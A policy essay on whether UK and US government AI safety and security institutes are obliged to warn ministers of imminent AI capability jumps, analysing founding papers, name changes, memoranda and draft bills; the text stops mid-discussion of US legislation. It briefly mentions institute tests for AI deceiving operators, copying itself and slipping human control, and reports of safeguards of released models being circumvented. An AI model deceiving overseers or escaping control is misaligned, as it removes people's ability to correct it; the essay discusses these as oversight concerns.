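# Do government AI safety institutes have a duty to warn?

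## What counts as a duty to warn, and how to test for one

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test and study advanced AI. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, and by 2026 the international network of such bodies had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Several no longer have "safety" in their names. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its US counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AI Security Institute, 2026). The question for all these bodies is whether they have to tell a minister if they see that AI is about to become much more capable.

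The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute mainly out of worry about being surprised by AI. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that set out the institute's tasks, says its mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected ...". In the paper, the science secretary Michelle Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The government also had more practical reasons, since AI companies ran most of the tests on their own models, outsiders could not check the results, and tests that touch on national security need secret knowledge that only a government holds.

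Testing is the core of a safety institute's job. Staff give a model tasks to find out whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, whether it can act for long stretches without human help, and how easily a user can get round its safeguards. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the rest of the work around these tests: research that improves them, standards that build on them, and cooperation with companies and other countries' institutes.

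Most of these bodies cannot order a company to do anything. The UK institute "is not a regulator", according to its founding paper, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Araujo and colleagues see advantages in this design, because a small expert body without regulatory powers avoids much of the procedure that comes with them and stays out of the political fight over how to regulate a large industry. British ministers also hold that regulation should mostly happen at the point where people use AI, as the minister Kanishka Narayan said in an April 2026 answer (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that governments outside the US and China had given almost none of their evaluation bodies the power to act on their findings. The EU's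 AI Office, which does regulate, is the main exception.

A duty to warn is separate from regulatory power, because a public body owes the duty to its own government, while regulatory powers apply to companies. A legislature could therefore impose a duty to warn on an institute that has no power over companies, and a full regulator may have no duty to warn its ministers.

### Frontier models, capability jumps and pre-release access

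A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level at the time. Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, was one in the spring of 2026. Which models qualify changes as more capable ones appear, so a rule that lists models by name soon becomes outdated.

A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is large and fast enough to overtake existing safeguards or plans. The clearest recent example is in hacking. The UK institute measures hacking ability by the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take a human expert. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, each of which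 would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 16 minutes on the institute's measure. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether this was a single leap or the start of a faster trend. Test scores alone can't establish whether it overtook anyone's safeguards.

Pre-release access lets an institute test a model before the public can use it. The UK institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, seven days before launch, according to miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Companies grant such access by choice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute has no legal power to compel it.

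### Remit, power, duty and practice

A remit is the set of tasks that a body's founding or governing document gives it. The AI Security Institute now says its remit is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" by doing research and testing countermeasures. An institute could do all of that through a yearly research report, and the remit doesn't specify any point at which it must alert someone.

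A power to warn permits an official to issue a warning but does not require it. Such a power is useful because officials mostly pass bad news up a chain of command, and an explicit power can let a director bypass a reluctant superior or speak in public without breaking any rule.

A duty to warn is a binding obligation to tell a named recipient about a danger once a stated condition holds. *Intelligence Agencies Have a "Duty to Warn" Endangered Persons* (Federation of American Scientists, 2015) describes a July 2015 directive that places such a duty on American intelligence agencies. An agency with credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping "shall have a duty to warn the intended victim" or whoever is responsible for protecting that person. It may stay silent only if one of the directive's exceptions applies. The Bank of England's duty to notify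 the Treasury is an obligation of the same kind.

Practice is what a body does out of habit or good sense. Findings from the UK institute's tests "feed into day-to-day engagement" with companies and national security partners, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The AI Security Institute (2026) also wrote directly to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on November 29, 2026. Practice can work so well that a government that gets frank briefings every week may never notice that nobody is obliged to give them. But it depends on people, and a new director or a quarrel with a minister can end it suddenly.

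The difference between a remit, a power, a habit and a duty matters when an institute sees a capability jump coming and tells no one. If it had only a remit to study the risk, it may still have done its job. If it had a power to warn, it chose not to use it, and that choice may have been a terrible one. If it was in the habit of briefing ministers, they will feel let down. Only if it had a duty to warn has somebody broken a rule that an inquiry can hold them to.

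### Six questions to ask of any body

Founding documents seldom contain the phrase "duty to warn", so a reader has to look for the parts of one.

1. Is there a trigger, meaning a condition that brings the duty into force?
2. Does the text use "must", or only "may"?
3. Does it name a recipient?
4. Does it set a deadline?
5. Must the recipient respond?
6. Does the obligation rest on a law, an executive order, or a policy paper that a minister can change?

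The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Critical Information (CRITIC)* is a working example from outside AI. Under this directive, American intelligence bodies "shall identify and report" grave threats, alerting the president and the National Security Council. The duty applies to information about threats "so significant that they require the immediate attention of the President". Deciding which threats qualify takes judgment, so the directive lists examples, such as a physical attack on critical infrastructure, and tells officials to resolve doubt in favor of sending the alert.

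A trigger for AI could instead use a test score, which is harder to dispute, but a score can't separate a large jump from a very large one once a model completes nearly every task. The longest task in the UK institute's hacking tests takes an expert 12 hours. A trigger tied to the release of a new model could miss advances that come from revising an existing one. The UK institute had already reported on Mythos Preview when it received a revised version, which completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that attack before.

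The Scottish Government's *Drafting Matters!* tells drafters to impose obligations with "must" and to avoid the older "shall", which American directives still use. Justice Canada's *Expressing Permission, Powers or Rights* reserves "may" for permissions, powers and rights. The verb is strong evidence of whether a duty exists, but it is not conclusive. Justice Canada notes that courts have sometimes read a duty into "may" when the purpose of an Act supported that reading and all the conditions for using the power were met. "Will" is weaker evidence of a duty, because in a policy paper it expresses an intention. Under its founding paper, the UK institute "will appropriately share its findings with policymakers", and "appropriately" leaves the institute to decide what to share.

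The same sentence also lists regulators, private companies, international partners and the public. That list is so broad that no particular person on it could complain of not being told. The CRITIC directive is better because it specifies the president and the National Security Council as recipients. The recipient's rank also matters, because a warning that must pass through several layers of officials can stall at any of them.

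The directive is weaker on timing than one might expect. It requires agency heads to ensure "timely" reporting, but sets no limit in hours and leaves the handling of alerts to procedures from the National Security Agency. For AI, a deadline this vague could make a duty to warn useless. The UK institute had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for one week before launch, so a warning in a quarterly report could easily have come after the model's release.

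The president also doesn't have to answer a CRITIC alert. An "act or explain" rule would require the recipient to act on the warning or give reasons for not acting. Without such a rule, a minister can read a warning, do nothing and leave no record of why.

How long an obligation lasts depends on the kind of document that creates it. Only a legislature can repeal a law, but a president can revoke an executive order with a signature, and a minister can replace one policy paper with another. The UK institute's founding paper now carries a banner marking it as a publication of the Sunak government of 2022 to 2024, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts in the institute's mandate within 15 months. In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 percent of the provisions on general-purpose AI are in binding law. The CRITIC directive falls between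 a law and a policy paper. Its authority comes from the National Security Act of 1947 and an executive order, but it is an administrative text, and the director of national intelligence cancelled an older directive on the same subject by issuing this one.

Three of the six answers determine whether a duty exists. Without a trigger, a "must" and a named recipient, there is only a power or a vague promise. A deadline and a required response make a duty useful. The legal footing determines how firmly it binds and who can abolish it. By this measure, the CRITIC directive creates a real duty, but its deadline and required response have gaps. It covers only the intelligence community, so it doesn't apply to an AI safety institute unless the president designates the institute as a member, or the intelligence director and the head of the institute's department do so jointly. *Safety Features for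 a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a version of CRITIC for dangerous AI capabilities within a government-led project to build highly general AI. Contractors as well as officials could write the alert. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) had earlier proposed a coordinating office that would collect reports of such capabilities for the US government, ideally before a model's release.

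### One clause in two wordings

Imagine that a government publishes a policy paper on its AI institute with this sentence in it:

> The Institute will monitor progress in advanced AI and may share significant findings with relevant parts of government where appropriate.

That sentence gives the institute a remit to monitor and a power to share, but no duty to warn. A minister could still quote it in Parliament as proof that the government will hear of trouble early. It has no trigger, because "significant" and "where appropriate" let the institute decide when, if ever, to share. The word "may" also makes sharing optional. "Relevant parts of government" could mean the prime minister's office or a junior analyst. There is no deadline, so staff who watched a model break into a simulated power company in March could write it up for the annual report in December and still comply in full. Nobody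 has to reply, and the next minister can delete the sentence.

Now take the same idea as a section of an Act:

> If the Director has reasonable grounds to believe that an AI model, released or unreleased, can defeat a safeguard on which public safety depends, or will be able to within six months, the Director must notify the Secretary of State in writing within 72 hours. Within 14 days of that notice the Secretary of State must tell Parliament what the government will do, or why it will do nothing.

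The director must still judge when the duty applies, but a court or an inquiry can later test that judgment against the "reasonable grounds to believe" standard by asking what the director knew and when. The duty covers unreleased models and treats a revised version of an old model like a new one. The director must notify one office-holder, the minister, who must then give Parliament a plan or a reason for not having one. If the institute had found something alarming in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the day it got access, a 72-hour limit would have required it to warn the minister at least four days before launch. Removing the section requires a vote.

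Small changes would undo most of this. If the first "must" becomes "may", the 72-hour deadline has no force, because the director no longer has to send a notice. If "the department" replaces "the Secretary of State", the warning may get no further than a desk officer. If the same text moves from the Act to a policy paper, five of the six answers stay the same, but the minister whom a warning would embarrass can withdraw the clause.

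The strong wording has weaknesses too. A director who fears a false alarm can demand very strong evidence before accepting that there are "reasonable grounds", and the clause lacks the CRITIC rule that doubt favors sending the alert. A public statement to Parliament might reveal a vulnerability to attackers before anyone has fixed it. The clause also gives the institute no new way to see what companies are building, and a director who has never had access to a model will struggle to find reasonable grounds for believing anything about it.

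## The UK institute's remit and its change of name in 2025

The UK institute is a good first case for the six questions because its founders gave it a mission that sounds a lot like a promise to warn. They set out that mission in a command paper, a document that ministers formally present to Parliament to explain what the government intends to do. A command paper creates no legal obligations.

### What the founders asked for in 2023

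The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that the UK government had announced in April 2023. In the founding paper, the government gave the institute three initial functions: to test advanced AI systems, do basic safety research, and help companies, governments, researchers and the public exchange information.

The tests would cover four areas. Staff would check for "dual-use" abilities, meaning those that could help an attacker as well as an honest user, for example in hacking or biology. They would study effects on society, including bias and harm to democracy, and they would try to break AI systems' safeguards. They would also look for signs that people could lose control of a system, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself. The government added that tests for loss of control might track whether people could use AI to create more powerful AI, since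 that could lead to rapid advances. The founders therefore saw jumps in capability as something the institute might at least try to measure.

The institute's research was partly meant to guard against bad tests. The government conceded that evaluators can underestimate what a system can do and suggested that the institute work on this problem. An institute that underestimates today's models will probably also be late to notice a sudden increase in capabilities.

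Ministers would hear about a jump through the institute's third function, information exchange. The institute was to set up information channels "on a voluntary basis" with policymakers, international partners, companies, academics and the public. The drafters probably wrote "voluntary" with companies in mind, because the government had no power to make them share information. But as written, the word applies to every channel, including the one to policymakers.

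Another passage comes closer to a warning route. The institute would work with the Central AI Risk Function, then a new unit in the science department, to "feed up to date information from the frontier" into government. The passage names a recipient for the information, but it doesn't specify which minister would see it or what would make an item urgent.

The founders also ruled out the institute acting on its findings by itself. It would not be a regulator and would "not determine government regulation", though its research would inform the people who did. This makes the loose wording on information exchange more serious, because an institute that finds something alarming in a model can tell the company, publish the finding or tell the government, but only the government can force anyone to act on it.

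### Whether "minimise surprise" means "warn"

There is a decent argument that the institute's original mission was to warn. The founders wanted to minimize surprise "to the UK and humanity". If staff correctly forecast a jump in AI capabilities but told no one outside the institute, the country would be just as surprised as if the institute had never existed. They would also have to share the forecast before the jump happened. The government also expected better tests to act as "an early warning system for some of the most concerning risks".

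A closer reading weakens the argument. "Minimise" sets no standard, so it's hard to say how much surprise would count as failure. The founders also said the institute would pursue its mission by developing the "sociotechnical infrastructure" needed to understand the risks of AI and govern it, which mostly means tests, tools and research. The remark about early warning was a prediction about what progress in testing would bring to governments and companies, not an instruction to the institute's director.

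The institute is probably best described as having had a mission to warn but no duty to do so. A director who foresaw a jump in AI capabilities and stayed silent would have failed at the job without breaking any rule. Still, a director could have cited the mission to insist on a meeting with a reluctant minister, and an inquiry could have asked how the institute's silence was consistent with its mission to minimize surprise.

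### From surprise to understanding

The institute's mission changed before its name did. The AI Safety Institute's old government web page, *About us*, repeated the 2023 wording. But in May 2024 the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* that its "core work" was building the capacity to assess risks empirically "so that policymakers are informed".

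By the institute's first anniversary in November 2024, this idea had become its mission. Its director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, wrote that the aim was "to equip governments with an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems" (Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*). The institute changed its name three months later, so the new name can't be why the mission no longer mentioned surprise. Later the institute replaced "empirical" with "scientific" and "safety" with "the risks posed" to give the current wording.

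The new mission is in some ways an improvement. "Governments" is a more useful audience than "humanity", and an outsider can more easily check whether an institute has produced scientific understanding than whether it has prevented surprise. But the new wording includes no requirement about timing, so even a very late account of a capability jump would fulfill it.

Some of the older idea survives. According to the AI Security Institute's *About* page, its work includes informing policymakers in the UK and allied governments about "emerging capabilities and risks", and "emerging" suggests telling them fairly early. Ministers also still take the possibility of a jump seriously. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in a written answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the government was preparing for "the possibility of very rapid progress". Yet when Narayan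 (2026) explained to MPs that October why the institute mattered, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, he again emphasised understanding, saying that government needed the expertise to understand the risks for itself instead of relying solely on the companies.

Publishing results can't fully replace telling ministers. The institute tested 16 models in its first year, but Ilott and Leung wrote that it could not release all the results because they often contained sensitive material. They also wrote that such results should give governments a basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene". Unpublished results can do that only if somebody briefs the government privately, and under its mission the institute decides when to do so.

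### The change of name

Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. He told the audience, "We reject the doomsayers and the pessimists" (Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the word "security" better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks, and listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects would be the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks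 to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute would also work closely with the defense ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

Kyle told Onwurah that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He left those to other parts of his department, which was already funding work on discrimination through the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

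In the letter, Kyle also reported a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security, so he was evidently receiving news of these advances. He wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. A minister could therefore add to the institute's tasks without a law or new policy paper. Kyle used that authority to widen the testing, but the letter does not include a similar instruction to warn him.

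### Had the priorities changed?

Kyle maintained that the institute's priorities hadn't changed. In *AI Security Institute*, his written statement to Parliament on the day of the letter, Kyle (2025) described security as among "the priorities they have always focussed on". Hogarth likewise said the institute had focused on security from the start. The government's press release was less consistent. It quoted Kyle's promise that the institute's work "won't change", but elsewhere called the announcement a "reset" and the institute "revitalised".

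Some outsiders thought the change narrowed the institute's remit. The technology news site eWeek called it "a significant departure from its original mandate", noting that the government's stated aim in 2023 was to explore every risk, from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, feared instead that "under the banner of security" the institute would give AI systems superficial checks and clear them for military use before they were ready. She wanted the testing kept separate from partnerships with AI companies.

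The institute's founding paper contradicts Kyle on bias. In it, the government listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the institute's testing priorities and suggested that staff develop ways to analyze training data for bias. The paper never mentioned freedom of speech, so Kyle did not narrow the institute's original remit by excluding that subject.

He was closer to the truth about what the institute actually did. Its first published results, from tests in April 2024, covered hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. Its advisory board then included a deputy national security adviser and the head of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. "Always" was an exaggeration, since effects on society were on the institute's list of tests by that November, but security had plainly come first in practice well before Kyle changed the name.

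Loss of control is a better test of whether the institute narrowed its remit, since Kyle left it out of his list of examples. But he returned to it at the end of the letter, citing a warning by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that risks might come "from the models themselves". The institute went on to study the subject quite heavily. Its first grant fund under the new name offered researchers up to £200,000 each for projects that included keeping highly capable systems under human oversight and control (UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*). A later consortium, the Alignment Project, is distributing up to £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords quoted the institute's warning of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" (Westminster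 Brief's *Superintelligent AI*).

The institute also kept studying effects on people that have little to do with weapons or crime. It published a study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people, and in June 2026 it released a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when someone asks. But the research areas it now gives as examples do not include bias. The critics were right that the remit shrank there, but it did not narrow as widely as Kyle's list suggested.

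The loss of bias research probably matters little for a duty to warn, because such research is unlikely to reveal a jump in capabilities. The work on autonomy matters much more. It includes measuring how well AI systems can do AI research on their own, and a sharp rise in that ability could be one of the earliest signs that progress is about to speed up. Khlaaf's worry about company partnerships also matters, because an institute that depends on companies' goodwill for early access to their models has some reason to soften what it tells ministers about those models.

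### The promise of a statutory footing

Putting the institute on a statutory footing would mean writing its existence and tasks into an Act of Parliament. Without such an Act, its survival depends on budgets and ministers' support. In 2023 the Sunak government promised to fund it for the rest of the decade, provided it showed that it still needed the money. The institute now has £66 million a year.

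The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised the institute a basis in law as well as funding. On July 26 Kyle (2024), in *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, told Parliament that a law on the most powerful AI models would put the institute on a statutory footing and give it "a permanent remit", and that a consultation would follow "shortly". In November he said the bill would also make the institute independent of his department, according to Tech Monitor. Hersey (2024), in *UK’s AI safety code won’t be stricter when made law*, reported that he repeated this to MPs in December. The institute's leaders clearly wanted the change. Ilott and Leung called it "a critical step towards giving us the power and independence required" to do their job.

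As late as February 3, 2025, the government told Parliament that the planned law would "strengthen the role of the AI Safety Institute" (Parallel Parliament (2025)). Three weeks later, Kyle did not mention legislation in his letter or written statement on the new name.

After that, ministers became steadily vaguer. An MP asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. In a written reply, *AI Security Institute*, the junior minister Clark (2025) argued for regulating AI at the point of use and did not mention powers for the institute. That same month a minister told the House of Lords that it would be "very wrong to try to rush" and that a consultation was still to come (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*). In October a peer asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions, and Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security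 Institute*, also made no commitment. By February 2026 the government had published neither a draft AI law nor a consultation, according to Lord Chris Holmes' *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026). Holmes was promoting his own bill, so he had a reason to stress the gap, but the ministers' answers are consistent with his account.

The pressure grew during 2026. In a Lords exchange that June, a peer said the institute had found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and that the company had released Fable 5 anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have legal power to delay or prevent such launches (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*). In October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary", which commits the government to very little.

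The government proposed one relevant change to the law that month, as a new clause in a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. According to Smith's critical article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Such powers might help officials foresee a jump, but they would not oblige the institute to warn anyone. In November the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The institute still has no statutory footing, more than two years after Kyle first promised it.

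The promised law might not have created a duty to warn. Ministers said it would bring permanence, independence and firmer commitments from companies, but didn't mention what the institute would have to tell ministers. Independence might even have made warnings less reliable, because officials inside a department routinely brief their ministers, while staff of a separate body do so less automatically and need clearer rules. But a bill would at least have let any MP propose an amendment adding a duty to warn.

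### The six questions applied

On the six questions, the UK institute has no duty to warn.

| Question | Founding paper of 2023 | Current mission and Kyle's 2025 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a trigger? | No | No |
| "Must" or "may"? | "Will", weakened by "appropriately" | Neither; they describe the institute's work |
| Is there a named recipient? | Only broad groups such as policymakers, plus one unit for routine updates | "Governments" and "policymakers" |
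| Is there a deadline? | No | No |
| Must the recipient respond? | No | No |
| What is the legal footing? | A policy paper from an earlier government | A web page and a minister's letter |

The institute has a remit to inform governments, and the founding paper's sentence about sharing findings amounts to a power to warn. It also has at least some practice of contacting the head of government directly, since its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November 2026.

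A minister could quickly impose a duty to warn, without an Act of Parliament, in the way that Kyle changed the testing. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, and the responsible minister could instruct its director by letter to report any expected capability jump within 72 hours. That instruction would set a trigger, an obligation, a recipient and a deadline. The duty would be weak, because the same minister could withdraw it in another letter.

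## The US center's remit from 2023 to 2026

In October 2024, President Joe Biden gave the US center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, a written instruction to report its test findings to the president at least once a year. A British minister could give the same kind of instruction now. Since 2024, the US center has changed its name twice and lost some of its tasks, and it is unclear whether Biden's instruction still binds anyone.

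### The founding order and the 2024 vision

Congress has never passed a law establishing the center. Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and two days later the Commerce Department announced the institute, which it housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory. The order doesn't mention an AI safety institute. In it, Biden called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations of AI systems" and told NIST to develop ways of testing for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology. The department created the institute to do that work.

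The institute therefore started with even less of a mission to warn than its British counterpart. Biden's order required some developers to tell the Commerce Department about their largest models, but the institute had no matching obligation to give the White House its assessment of those models.

In May 2024 the institute published a strategic vision with three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread good safety practices, and to support organizations that work on AI safety. It planned to test advanced models for existing and emerging risks, so its staff might well have spotted a jump in capabilities. But the director could have met all three goals without telling the president about it.

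### The 2024 memorandum and its yearly report

Biden went further on October 24, 2024, in a National Security Memorandum on AI, a written order to federal agencies that gave the institute work with deadlines. Within 180 days, the institute had to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Staff were to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts by themselves, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. This last check came close to a test for an approaching jump in AI abilities, much like the one the UK institute's founders had suggested.

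The reporting instruction is unusually firmly worded. The institute "shall submit" a report to the president, through the national security adviser, within 270 days "and at least annually thereafter". In it, the institute had to summarize the findings of safety tests it had run or received, and state whether the models had needed extra safeguards, whether those had worked, and how good the testing methods were.

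A yearly report is a slow way to warn people. It is due on a fixed date whether or not anything dangerous has happened, so a jump that staff found a week after one report might not be reported until the next, 51 weeks later. Another Biden rule partly covered this gap. If the institute found risks in its first round of tests, it had to share the results with the national security adviser as well as the developer. That rule was a duty to warn because it had a trigger, an obligation and a named recipient. But it was narrow, because companies could refuse the tests and the rule set no deadline for telling the adviser.

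Under Biden's most explicit rule about dangerous models, if the institute or another agency concluded that a model's capabilities could seriously harm public safety, the institute was to tell the model's developer on the government's behalf. Telling the developer is sensible, but it may leave the president unaware of a capability that the developer will often know about already.

President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025. Three days later, he issued another order telling his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and have the agencies suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy. The review covered the memorandum because Biden had called for it in the 2023 order. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump wrote that he had "revoked my predecessor's attempt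 to paralyze this industry", but this does not show what happened to the memorandum.

There is some reason to think the instruction to report yearly survived. Revoking an executive order doesn't automatically cancel a separate memorandum, and the center is still the AI industry's main contact in government, a role Biden gave it in the same document. But the Commerce Department left the yearly report out of every later list of the center's tasks. By July 2025, when the first report would have been due, the Trump administration had renamed the center and given it a new list of tasks. In 2026, House members who wanted the center to have a direct line to the White House drafted a new permission for it and didn't mention an existing duty. The instruction may still be valid on paper, but it would be unwise to count on anyone following it.

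### What changed in June 2025

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation on June 3, 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The statement also set out the center's tasks, which the table compares with those in the 2024 vision and memorandum.

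| Subject | Before June 2025 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with companies | Main government contact for voluntary testing | The same |
| Dangers to test for | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, malicious acts by AI without human help, AI that builds dangerous AI | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Foreign models | Not singled out | Capabilities, adoption, security flaws, backdoors and covert influence |
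| Guidance | Safety practices and ways to reduce risk | Security guidelines and voluntary standards |
| Work abroad | Cooperation on AI safety | Resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and US dominance of AI standards |
| Report to the president | At least once a year | Not mentioned |

The department kept more of the institute's remit than Lutnick's language suggested. The center would still make voluntary agreements with developers, test for the same main weapons risks, and work with the defense, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. A week later, NIST (2025) confirmed to its advisory committee that the center would stay inside NIST. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms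 Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

That is a fair description of the testing, but not of the forward-looking parts of the remit. The department dropped the explicit instruction to check whether AI can build dangerous AI. The word "demonstrable" adds to the problem, because staff can demonstrate a risk once a model has the ability in question, but a warning about a coming jump in ability has to rest on a trend or a forecast. A determined director could still cover these risks, since "such as" leaves the list open, though a cautious one could cite the same sentence as a reason to wait for proof.

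One addition that might help requires the center to assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems and the state of international competition. The center could therefore be the first part of the US government to notice that a Chinese company has leapt ahead, but the department didn't name anyone the center should tell. The list mentions the White House only once, where it says the center is to work with the Office of Science and Technology Policy on developing and running tests.

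Lutnick made all these changes in a press statement, at Trump's direction and without a vote in Congress, so a later secretary could add or remove a duty to warn just as easily.

### The change to "Super Intelligence"

The center's third name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name follows from *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that Trump signed on September 29, 2026. Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in their letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. He exempted existing rules, contracts and grants (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

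The day after Trump signed the order, NIST updated its general page on AI, which was first published in 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the center's new name on October 12, so the name almost certainly changed in the two weeks after the order.

The center's new name does not seem to come from a separate law or order. A mechanical swap of words would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", so somebody in the administration must have chosen the longer version. The State Department also went beyond swapping words in documents. An October cable extended the new wording to official titles, but not to legal language or historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). The Commerce Department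 probably took a similar view of what the order required. It did not need to ask Congress, because no law sets the center's name.

The September order did not change the center's tasks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six as in June 2025, nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable difference is that the center now works with "NIST staff" on standards, where the earlier list named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

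The order didn't change which technology the center studies either. Stanciuc explains that SI means whatever US law already defines as AI. The lawyer Dickey likewise concluded in *AI by any other name* that existing legal definitions stay as they are for now. That could change, because Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. The deadline passed in late November.

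The order's definition of "superintelligence" creates a problem for anyone who wants to write a duty to warn into American law. Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that AI companies typically use the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A legislator with that meaning in mind might require a warning when superintelligence is close, but the requirement would make no sense under the order's definition, which a good spam filter may already meet.

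### Two bills that would put the center into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, put forward two texts in June 2026 that would give the center a basis in law. The shorter one, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363, would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte introduced it on June 18 with four co-sponsors.

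In the U.S. House print of the bill from two days earlier, the director "shall" carry out a list of duties, including testing American and foreign frontier systems. These would include classified tests as well as the unclassified ones that the center leads now. The director must also assess trends in AI development and compare American and foreign systems on "key artificial intelligence capabilities milestones" that the director would choose. This work could easily give the center early knowledge of a jump in AI capabilities.

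The bill would make it optional to pass that knowledge to the White House, so a director who saw a jump coming and wrote to nobody would still comply. The director "may submit assessments and recommendations directly to" the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would allow a director to bypass NIST and the commerce secretary when giving a warning.

Every year the commerce secretary would have to send a report to the House science committee and the Senate commerce committee. The report would have to assess "any new or emerging capabilities" that may affect national or economic security, including those that the director expects AI systems to "plausibly" have in the coming years. So if the director expected such a capability, the secretary would have to tell Congress.

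The report is due 90 days after the president submits the budget, which by law should happen in early February. If the center foresaw a jump in AI capabilities in June 2027, the committees might not read about it until May 2028, and by then they would have learned of it from the model's advertising. The report doesn't go to the president.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is much more ambitious. Obernolte wrote this discussion draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and it combines a law for the center with rules for AI companies and limits on state AI laws. One of the center director's 27 duties would be to advise the commerce secretary, the president and other agencies on the safety and security of advanced AI, so a director who never advised the president would clearly be in breach. But the draft doesn't specify when the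 director must give this advice or what should prompt it, so a bland annual memo might be enough.

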